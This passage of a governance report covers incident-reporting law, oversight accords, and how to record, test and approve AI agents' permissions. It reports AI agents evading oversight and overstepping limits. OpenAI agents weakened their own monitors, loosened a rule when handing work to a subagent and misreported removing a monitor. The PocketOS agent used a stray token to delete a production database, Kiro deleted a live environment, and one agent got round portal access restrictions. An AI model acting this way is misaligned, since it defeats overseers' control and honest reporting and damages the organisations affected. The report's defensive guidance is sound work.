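| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
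| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers that follow the EU's code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

The figures in the last row come from a voluntary code, since Article 55 gives no number of days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). The developer then has to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

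Reporting deadlines also start at different moments. Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident (SpringLex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). A provider that spends two weeks proving its agent was responsible has therefore used nearly all of its time. For many high-risk uses where another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting, Article 73 requires AI Act reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, which should spare some organisations from reporting the same outage twice.

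### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models and prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to oversee the process.

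The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

Dates for the commitments were set on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

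The auditor's assessment is the only part of the accord that might be an outside test of containment. However, the December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and the White House gave no date for a finished audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. One auditor could try to break out of a company's sandbox while another only reviewed the design documents for a different company's sandbox, and both companies could say they had complied. The minimum standards due in January may settle this.

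Of the four records, the accord mentions only controls that resemble a containment protocol. Crowell & Moring observe that it refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", which could describe far more than the six companies that have committed to it.

### The ten federal practices

The fullest account of what a developer should test is the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA. It groups ten practices into five stages, which the National Law Review sets out:

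- Prepare (practices 1 and 2). Operators give agents only the access that their tasks need, route permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway, and block the ways an agent could relaunch itself or copy model weights. They design the controls on the assumption that agents will often find misconfigurations. They also run drills, score incidents by severity and give outsiders a channel for reporting problems.
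- Detect (practices 3 and 4). Operators monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches something out of bounds, and keep the logs where agents cannot alter them. They also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses.
- Respond (practices 5 and 6). Operators preserve the evidence, including actions that the system rejected. They shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials that the agents obtained.
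- Recover (practice 7). Operators rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors, network allowlists and stop mechanisms work before restarting. They confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and record the residual risk they have accepted.
- Report (practices 8 to 10). Operators notify every organisation whose systems the agent compromised, even if it was only a stepping stone to another target. They meet their legal reporting duties, share further details voluntarily with NIST and NSA, and publish what they can.

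The document covers all four records and calls for tests at several points. It says operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA quotes a sensible limit on this advice, that operators should use AI attackers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The document also recommends checking key facts with people and with models from a different family. That check would have helped METR's and Redwood's investigators, who relied on one of the attacking models.

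This guidance is voluntary. CISA said it was particularly for work on unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. According to the text, the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

### Criticism of the practices, and NIST's next steps

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that this audience leaves out the organisations that were harmed. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the real number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. The victims he lists include Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, and none was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

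He also criticises the four monitoring layers for omitting the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Similarly, the advice on revoking credentials covers only those the laboratory controls, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest itself.

The criticism is fair for deployers, since the document gives the retailer little help with monitoring what the agent's account does in the customer database. It is weaker for victims, because under the practices, laboratories should notify them, and an organisation that discovers an intruder can follow ordinary incident guidance whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The document also addresses credentials to some extent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it refers readers to a separate report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens.

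NIST plans to fill some of the gaps by revising SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced one from 2012. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The split follows the distinction Raunak and Cihon drew in May. The retailer's mass deletion would belong in the less certain Part B.

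Related work would cover autonomous agents. NIST may also update its guides to log management and information sharing, which ExecutiveGov identifies as SP 800-92 and SP 800-150. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, so for now deployers have to adapt the 2025 edition when they write a plan.

Deployers have other guidance. The May 2026 advice from six cyber agencies is for organisations that use agents, and the NSA encourages all such organisations to review it. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary and covers organisations that build their own agents as well as those that buy them.

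The Singapore framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and access at the design stage, giving it an identity that staff can trace to a responsible person, and deciding which actions need human approval. It also recommends testing agents before deployment, including whether they follow policy and call tools correctly, then introducing them gradually and monitoring them. Following these recommendations would produce a permission record and much of a deployment approval. The framework sets no deadline for reporting incidents to the government. For a company like the retailer, it is a more useful starting point than the American practices, although the American document has better guidance on what to do after containment fails.

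### Bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules requiring some AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer these systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

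After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown and check compliance through an audit or on-site inspection. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The text requires companies to maintain the capability, but not to test or drill it. The department might add a testing requirement when it writes the rules. Another clause weakens the incentive to test voluntarily, because a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose untested stop mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that it had just discovered the defect and had 30 days to fix it.

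Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming "or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Arguably the breach still falls outside red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents loose on the public internet are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so Congress should add explicit wording if it wants to cover the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

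In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act could change existing duties more. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting, which could weaken the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but she had not published its text by late November. Until Congress acts, developers have to plan for the current state laws.

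Two narrower proposals deal with what happens after an incident. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a five-member board to investigate major incidents, with no power to regulate.

### Where a test is compulsory

In the table, a test means that someone operates a control, attacks it or rehearses a plan.

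| Source | Status in December 2026 | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding on financial firms | Yes: response and recovery plans at least yearly, and system changes |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Yes for certain digital businesses: incident-handling roles and procedures. Others must assess whether their measures work |
| GDPR | Binding on most organisations handling personal data in the EU | Yes, as appropriate to the risk: regular testing of security measures |
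| AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by the provider before sale; no shutdown drill for deployers |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding on developers | Yes: adversarial testing of the model, which may not cover containment |
| SB 53 | Binding on frontier developers | No containment test or drill, unless the developer's own framework promises one |
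| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No containment test or drill |
| White House accord | Voluntary, six companies | An outside assessment of controls, with no set method |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary guidance | Recommended: attacks on controls and monitors, drills, checks before restart |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Recommended: tests before deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | No: companies would only have to maintain the capability |

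## Recording what an agent is allowed to do

No law in force sets out what a permission record for an AI agent should contain, so an organisation has to design its own. The most detailed official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies issued in May and which is voluntary. Its advice on identity and access is spread across chapters for developers, vendors and operators. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises companies to build "defensible records" of how they reduced the risk. Even if that forecast is wrong, staff need a permission record to configure the agent's access and to notice when somebody has changed it.

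### List the agents and name an owner for each

The list should include agents that the IT department did not install. A coding assistant on one developer's laptop belongs on it if the assistant can run commands. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from it. The comparison also reveals retired agents whose logins still work.

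Each agent needs its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys more easily when organisations leave them unchanged or share them between agents. When agents share a login, as many of OpenAI's test agents did on its package server, the log doesn't show which agent acted, and staff can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others.

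The owner should be someone who can explain why the agent exists and can have it switched off. Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends an owner who understands both the technology and the business (*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, 2025). At the hypothetical retailer, the customer service manager is a better choice than the database administrator, who can explain the login but may not know whether anyone still needs it.

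### List what the agent can reach

AI systems come with many logins that belong to software and not to people. Saul names six kinds, including service accounts, keys for outside services and the trust that one agent places in another, and reports that they never appear in the inventories incident responders use. His remedy is a current inventory that gives each login's permissions, its human owner, the business function it supports and a tested way to revoke it. (How quickly revocation takes effect is a matter for the containment test.)

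The inventory also has to cover credentials an agent could find. In May 2026 OpenAI discovered that a model had used an exposed key without authorisation while answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. A list of the credentials issued to the model would not have included that key. Somebody therefore has to search the files and folders the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and either remove them or add them to the record.

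The record should show what each credential permits according to the service that accepts it, because the credential's name and its creator's memory are unreliable. It should then list the agent's tools and data, with separate entries for what the agent can read and what it can change.

### Separate access from authority

An agent's access is what its login permits, which can be broader than its authority, meaning what its task allows. The retailer's agent has a database login that can change any customer's address, but its task authorises it to change only the address of the customer who wrote in. A database can easily restrict a login to certain fields, but restricting it to the customer who sent a particular email is harder, so the harness has to enforce that limit by matching the sender to the record.

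The record should therefore state both the agent's task and its access, and name the control that covers any gap between them. Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that an agent's authority should match its current task instead of the access it received at deployment. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, also wants a separate policy layer to make and record each authorisation decision, so that it doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning.

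A gap between access and authority is dangerous even if the agent follows its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own access permits it, although the insider has no right to delete them. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy". The retailer is also exposed to it, because a stranger who cannot log in to the customer database can still email an agent that has access to it. A fraudster might forge a customer's email address and ask the agent to change the delivery address. The confirmation goes to the email address on file, so the real customer would at least find out.

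The agencies recommend a narrow statement of the task with explicit "do-not-do" rules. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Do-not-do rules offer little protection if they exist only in the agent's instructions, as in the Replit incident. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though further training helped. For each prohibition, the record should list the technical control that enforces it or state that there isn't one.

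### Set an expiry date and review the record

Both the credential and the permission behind it need to expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want short-lived credentials that expire when a job is complete, and they want extra rights for a sub-task to end as soon as the sub-task does. The retailer's agent works all day, so its harness renews the credentials every hour. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, but automatic renewal could continue for years without anyone checking whether the agent still needs the access. The permission therefore has its own end date, and only the owner can renew it.

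The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. The agencies recommend logging each change to an agent's identity or privileges and auditing regularly for drift, meaning gradual departures from what was approved.

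Staff should review the record on scheduled dates and whenever there is a new model, tool or owner, or any change to a login. They should save each version of the record rather than overwriting the last one. As Goli points out, a least-privilege policy, which limits an agent to the access its task needs, does not prove that the agent had only that access when an incident occurred.

### A completed record

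The retailer's record could fit on one page. The names and figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Customer-records agent, version 3; replaces the version of 3 August 2026 |
| Owner | Maria Lopes, customer service manager; deputy Tom Reid |
| Identity | One database login and one mail login, which no person or other agent uses |
| Permitted task | When a customer asks by email, change that customer's postal address or phone number and send a confirmation. One customer per request |
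| Forbidden | Deleting or merging records; reading or changing bank details; exporting lists; emailing anyone except the customer concerned; starting other agents |
| Tools | Read the shared mailbox, look up a customer, change a record, send a confirmation |
| Data | Reads name, email, address and phone number. Changes address and phone number only |
| Credentials | A database token and a mail token, which the harness renews hourly and the model cannot read. A search of the agent's machine on 28 October found no others |
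| Access wider than the task | The database login can change any customer's address, so the harness matches the sender to the record. The mail login can write to anyone, so the mail tool takes the recipient from the customer's record |
| Undoing mistakes | The database keeps old addresses and phone numbers for 90 days |
| Granted by | Owen Hart, head of data protection, on 2 November 2026, because staff could not keep up with about 200 requests a week |
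| Expires | 29 January 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Earlier review | After any change of model, harness, tool, login or owner |
| Last test | 29 October 2026: one unexpected result, which staff fixed and retested the next day |

The row on access beyond what the task requires is the one staff will be most tempted to leave blank. An investigator is likely to start there, because it lists what the agent could have done outside its job.

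The retailer may still fall short of guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Customers' home addresses are personal data. The retailer could reasonably argue that the risk is low because the agent changes only two fields and staff can reverse the changes. It should record that argument before an incident, because afterwards it could look like an excuse.

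### When an agent starts other agents or borrows a login

Some agents start other agents, often called subagents, to do part of a job. A subagent should receive only the access its part requires, and never more than the first agent has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should not change their own privileges. They also say that any delegation without prior approval needs an expiry time and a recorded grant chain, which shows who passed which authority to whom. Without the chain, an investigator who finds a subagent's login in a log may be unable to trace it to a human decision.

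The instructions can change during a handover even if the access doesn't. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI reported that two agents doing internal coding work had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". One agent treated an instruction about not sending messages as also applying to security alerts. The other removed a monitor so that its work would match existing code, then told the user it had not.

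Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that an agent removed a monitor that another agent had told it never to disable. When the agent passed the job to a subagent, it reworded the rule more loosely, and both agents then treated the looser wording as permission. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work that was not monitored.

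OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why the agents did this, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It suggests the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, and is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The remedy for a deployer is much the same either way. The harness should automatically attach the original limits to every subagent, so that the limits don't depend on how one agent describes them to another. The record should also cover whatever the agent launches. OpenAI has told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down workloads that can't be shown to have adequate monitoring.

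An agent that uses a person's login gains all of that person's rights, and the logs attribute its actions to that person. If a clerk at the retailer lets the agent work through the clerk's own account, for example, the agent gets the clerk's access to bank details, and revoking the login also locks the clerk out. An agent that has to act for individual users should keep its own identity. Each request should succeed only if both the user and the agent have permission for it, and the log should identify both.

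### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its database in April 2026 through a credential that nobody had meant its coding agent to use. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Crane, published a first-hand account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to its task.

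The token was for Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting the storage volume that held the database. The agent sent a single delete request. Nobody had to confirm it, and within nine seconds the live database and the backups stored with it were gone.

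The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the database in full, according to Abdelwahab's article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS could not have known this on the Saturday, so its clients still had to cope with the loss.

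The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit one to a single workspace, project or environment, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Abdelwahab is probably right that narrower tokens existed, but the limits he describes restrict where a token works, and Crane also objects to what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the live database.

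A permission record alone would not have stopped the agent, because the agent did not need to consult one. A record of the credentials that PocketOS had issued to the agent would have missed the token. A search of the files the agent could read should have found it, and checking what it permitted would have exposed the problem. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token permitted. An expiry date might also have helped, since Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived.

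Careful checking could also have revealed that the deletion would be permanent. Another customer had lost a volume through the same programming interface on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee said that the documentation described such deletions as permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the programming interface after the PocketOS incident. An entry in PocketOS's records on how to undo mistakes might have led someone to keep a recent backup elsewhere, though it could not have created a recovery window at Railway.

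Written instructions against destructive actions did not stop the agent. When Crane asked it for an explanation afterwards, it listed the instructions it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause. The rule it quoted most fully was about commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so its wording arguably did not cover a request to a hosting company.

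### Testing the record

The test has two parts. Staff first compare the recorded permissions with the effective ones, meaning those that the systems actually grant. They then attempt forbidden actions that will do no harm if they succeed. At the retailer, it would go like this:

1. The database administrator exports the login's permissions from the live database, including any that it inherits from a group, and compares them with the record line by line. The mail administrator does the same.
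2. An engineer creates two dummy customers, so that a failed control damages nothing real.
3. The engineer signs in with the agent's credentials and makes a permitted change. If this fails, later refusals may only mean that the password has expired.
4. The engineer attempts each forbidden action, first directly under the agent's login and then through the agent's tools.
5. The engineer saves the time, the request, the response and the configuration for every attempt, using logs that the agent cannot alter.

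Most of the attempts can run on a copy of the database. But the copy may have different permissions from the original, so the engineer should repeat a few of the attempts on the live system with a dummy customer.

Asking the agent to delete a customer and watching it decline is not a substitute. This shows how the model responded to one request, while the login might still permit the deletion. The results of the direct attempts could look like this:

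| Attempt under the agent's login | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change a dummy customer's phone number | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| Delete a dummy customer | Refused | Refused by the database |
| Change a dummy customer's bank details | Refused | Refused by the database |
| Merge the two dummy customers | Refused | Succeeded, because the merge function runs with an administrator's rights |
| Email a test mailbox outside the customer file | Succeeds, a known gap | Succeeded; the agent's mail tool refused the same request |

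The merge result shows why comparing permissions isn't enough by itself. The exported list correctly showed that the login could not delete records directly, but the login could run a function that deleted one. The retailer withdraws the login's right to use that function, repeats the attempt and keeps both results. An investigator will probably trust a log that contains a failure and its repair more than one in which everything passed the first time.

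### What narrow permissions cost

People often give agents broad access to save time. The fictional company in the guidance gives its procurement agent wide access "to reduce friction", and Abdelwahab blames the PocketOS token on the path of least resistance. Narrow access does take more time, because the agent stops whenever a job needs a field or tool that isn't in its record, until a person decides whether to add it. Short-lived credentials need software to issue them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action and a central policy check on every request, which a small retailer may be unable to build. They don't rank their recommendations, so a company with a limited budget has to choose among them.

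Goli replies that controls should be scaled to the possible harm. An agent that summarises public documents needs far fewer controls than one that can move money or change records. Saul suggests starting with a single system. For the retailer, the essentials are two restricted logins, a one-page record and a short test, and it can reuse much of that work for the next agent. The work is harder to justify for an agent whose tasks change every day, such as a coding agent. Giving such an agent broad rights inside a disposable environment with no live credentials will often take less work than listing every action it may take.

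Narrow permissions also produce more refusals, and agents sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for another way in. The PocketOS agent started searching for a token after a credential didn't work. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. Broad access wouldn't solve this, because it would permit the damage directly. But an organisation that tightens one login and leaves stray tokens in nearby files may only redirect the agent to them. Organisations should search for stray credentials before they narrow permissions, and a refusal during normal work should pause the task and alert the owner.

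## Approving a deployment, a change and a restart

At the hypothetical retailer, the head of data protection granted the agent's access. The operations director decides separately whether starting the agent is worth the risk, because she is responsible for the service.

Under the October federal practices, operators should assess the risk before they start a training run, evaluation or deployment, and one assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review. US government agencies have firmer duties. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the White House budget office (OMB), directs them to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. The compliance software company FairNow summarises these practices as testing before deployment, human oversight, and an impact assessment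 that covers purpose, data, likely effects, costs, a reassessment date and an independent review. In federal memo text published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), the independent review comes before anyone accepts the risk.

A private company could use that list but would have to add the exact version of the model and harness. Otherwise, nobody could later show that the agent that caused the damage was the one somebody approved.

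### What the approval contains

The approval should identify the model version, the harness version and the agent's standing instructions, since a change to any of them can alter what the agent does. It can define the agent's scope by citing a numbered permission record. The full test results, including failures, should be attached with the date and configuration of each test.

Residual risk needs concrete wording, such as "a parcel could go to a fraudster before a clerk notices", because an investigator can't compare a rating of "low" with what happened. The conditions for withdrawal should be events that somebody will see. The approver needs the power to refuse, which in practice means a refusal delays the launch and nobody more senior can quietly launch anyway.

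The retailer's approval could look like this, again with invented names and figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The customer-records agent may start on 5 November 2026. Approval ends on 29 January 2027, with the permission record |
| Model | The supplier's version dated 14 September 2026, called by its dated name |
| Harness | Version 2.4, with revision 11 of the standing instructions |
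| Scope | Permission record, version 3. No more than 60 requests a day |
| Human review | A clerk checks every change within one working day |
| Risk assessment | 30 October 2026. Main risks: a forged email redirects a delivery; the agent changes the wrong customer's record |
| Tests relied on | Permission test of 29 October, with the failed merge check and its retest; 150 invented customer emails on 30 October, two handled wrongly; stop test of 3 November |
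| Residual risk accepted | A parcel could leave for a false address before the clerk's check. The retailer will refund the customer |
| Objection | The IT manager wanted to wait until the harness could detect forged senders. Overruled until 29 January because a clerk checks every change |
| Withdrawal | The duty manager suspends the agent after any attempt at a forbidden action, any change for a customer who did not write in, three wrong changes in a week, or an hour without logs |
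| Earlier request | Refused on 30 October, because nobody had yet tested the stop mechanism |
| Approver | Janet Oakes, operations director, 4 November 2026 |

Oakes may not enjoy signing the objection row. If a fraudster does redirect a parcel, the row proves that she knew about the risk and went ahead, but also that she considered it, had a reason and set a date to review it. She would be in a much worse position if the IT manager remembered warning her and there was no record of it.

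### Changes that reopen the approval

Four kinds of change should send the agent back to the approver:

- A new model version. The same instructions can produce different behaviour, and in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, some models repeated the mistake more often than others. The retailer would have to repeat its 150 emails, but not the test of the database login, which refuses a deletion whichever model requests it.
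- A new tool. If the retailer adds a tool for issuing refunds, a forged email can cost it money directly. Staff have to test the new tool together with the old ones, because an agent can combine them.
- Wider data. Access to order histories would make a leak more serious. Letting the agent open attachments would give attackers another place to plant instructions.
- Less human review. If the clerk starts checking one change in ten, the reason for overruling the IT manager has gone.

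Reduced review is the easiest of these to miss because the software stays the same, so no technical process records a change. It can happen informally when a clerk goes on leave. The Australian Signals Directorate advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The approver should therefore decide whether to reduce checking, after seeing the error rate from the period of full checking.

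Correcting a spelling mistake in the confirmation email shouldn't need the operations director's approval. The owner can approve small changes and log why they count as small.

### When the supplier changes the model

A one-time approval is reliable only if the model stays the same until the deployer changes it. Suppose the retailer had used a general model name that always points to the supplier's newest version. The retailer tests the agent in October and approves it in November, and the supplier replaces the model in December. Every entry in the approval still looks correct, but the test results are for a model the retailer no longer uses.

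Security monitoring might not reveal the switch. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop thought ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts could miss changes in a model's behaviour. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive advises deployers to know which model each agent is running on.

Calling the model by a dated version name, where the supplier offers one, solves much of the problem. The harness can also log the version the supplier reports with each response and pause the agent if that version changes. But a supplier might alter a filter or hidden instructions without changing the version name. The retailer can watch for this by running the same 150 test emails every week. A rise from two errors to 15 would justify suspending the agent, while a rise from two to four could easily be chance.

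The workshop participants wanted contracts to have stronger terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, and a deployer could ask in the same clause for notice before a model is changed or retired. Suppliers retire old versions, so an approval should expire before the model is withdrawn. Automatic updates to the harness can also change the system after approval, but refusing them may leave a known security flaw open. A short, pre-agreed set of tests for urgent updates is probably the best compromise.

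### Restarting after an incident

An incident is evidence that the original approval rested on a wrong assumption, so that approval can't also authorise the restart. The person who signed it may be slow to see the mistake, and by then there will be pressure to clear a backlog of work. If the organisation is large enough, someone else should decide whether to restart.

Suppose the retailer had never found the flaw in its merge function, and the agent used it to remove several thousand customer records. Under the federal recovery practice, as the National Law Review sets it out, the restart would go like this:

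1. Staff rebuild the harness, tools and settings from copies they have verified. A developer would do the same with the model's weights.
2. They withdraw the agent's right to use the merge function, and report the flaw if another company wrote it.
3. They check that the monitors, logs, network allowlist, stop mechanism and permission limits all work on the rebuilt system.
4. They replay the incident against the strengthened controls.
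5. The approver records the decision and the residual risk, and the team writes an after-action report.

Replay can mean two things, which test different parts of the system. In one, staff take the agent's recorded requests from the log and resend them in order to a copy of the rebuilt system. The model plays no part, so the result is repeatable. If the repair has worked, the database should refuse the first merge and an alert should reach the duty manager.

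To find out what the agent would try after a refusal, staff have to give the live model the same starting conditions and let it run. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the agent won't repeat its mistake. If an agent would repeat its mistake in 18% of runs, there is a 37% chance that five independent runs would all be clean, and about a 2% chance that twenty would. For a mistake that occurs once in 100 runs, it takes about 300 runs to reduce the chance that all of them are clean to 5%.

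Most deployers won't run 300 trials, and they can't foresee every route an agent might take, as OpenAI found after its restart on 7 July. The residual risk after a restart therefore includes routes nobody has thought of, so the approver should limit what the agent could do if it found one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends deploying agents incrementally, and it makes sense to restart them that way too. The retailer could begin with 20 requests a day and have a clerk approve each change before it takes effect.

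It could also wait. If a clerk needs five minutes for each address change, doing all 200 by hand takes about 17 hours a week. That adds work, but not so much that anyone needs to restart the agent before the replay is finished.

An incident during training creates an extra problem for developers, because the model may have learned from it. Under the federal practices, developers should design a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

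### The Kiro outage

Approving an agent for use is separate from approving the changes it makes to live systems. In December 2025, a customer-facing service at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times first reported the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but didn't get it.

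Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

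The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. A role with too many permissions explains why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone, or any software, chose to delete a live environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the damage by hand. But it also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Either somebody had switched that off or the engineer approved the action. Amazon hasn't said which, though Kiro's settings and its log of authorisation requests would show it. Even if the engineer did approve the action, the approval would have come from the person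 who started the job, with no second reviewer.

Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems). The Decoder sees some tension between this and blaming the user, but the two can be consistent, because a second reviewer also catches human errors. The need for one was familiar long before AI agents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that no second technician had reviewed. Still, the new rule does suggest that one engineer's permission had not been enough. Amazon's wording leaves open whether a colleague reviews each change or only the grant of access, and only the first would put a second person between the agent and the deletion.

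Reports often confuse this rule with a later one reported at Amazon's retail business, which had four serious outages in a week in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the retail incidents involved AI, and that in that incident an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

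### Approvals given as a formality

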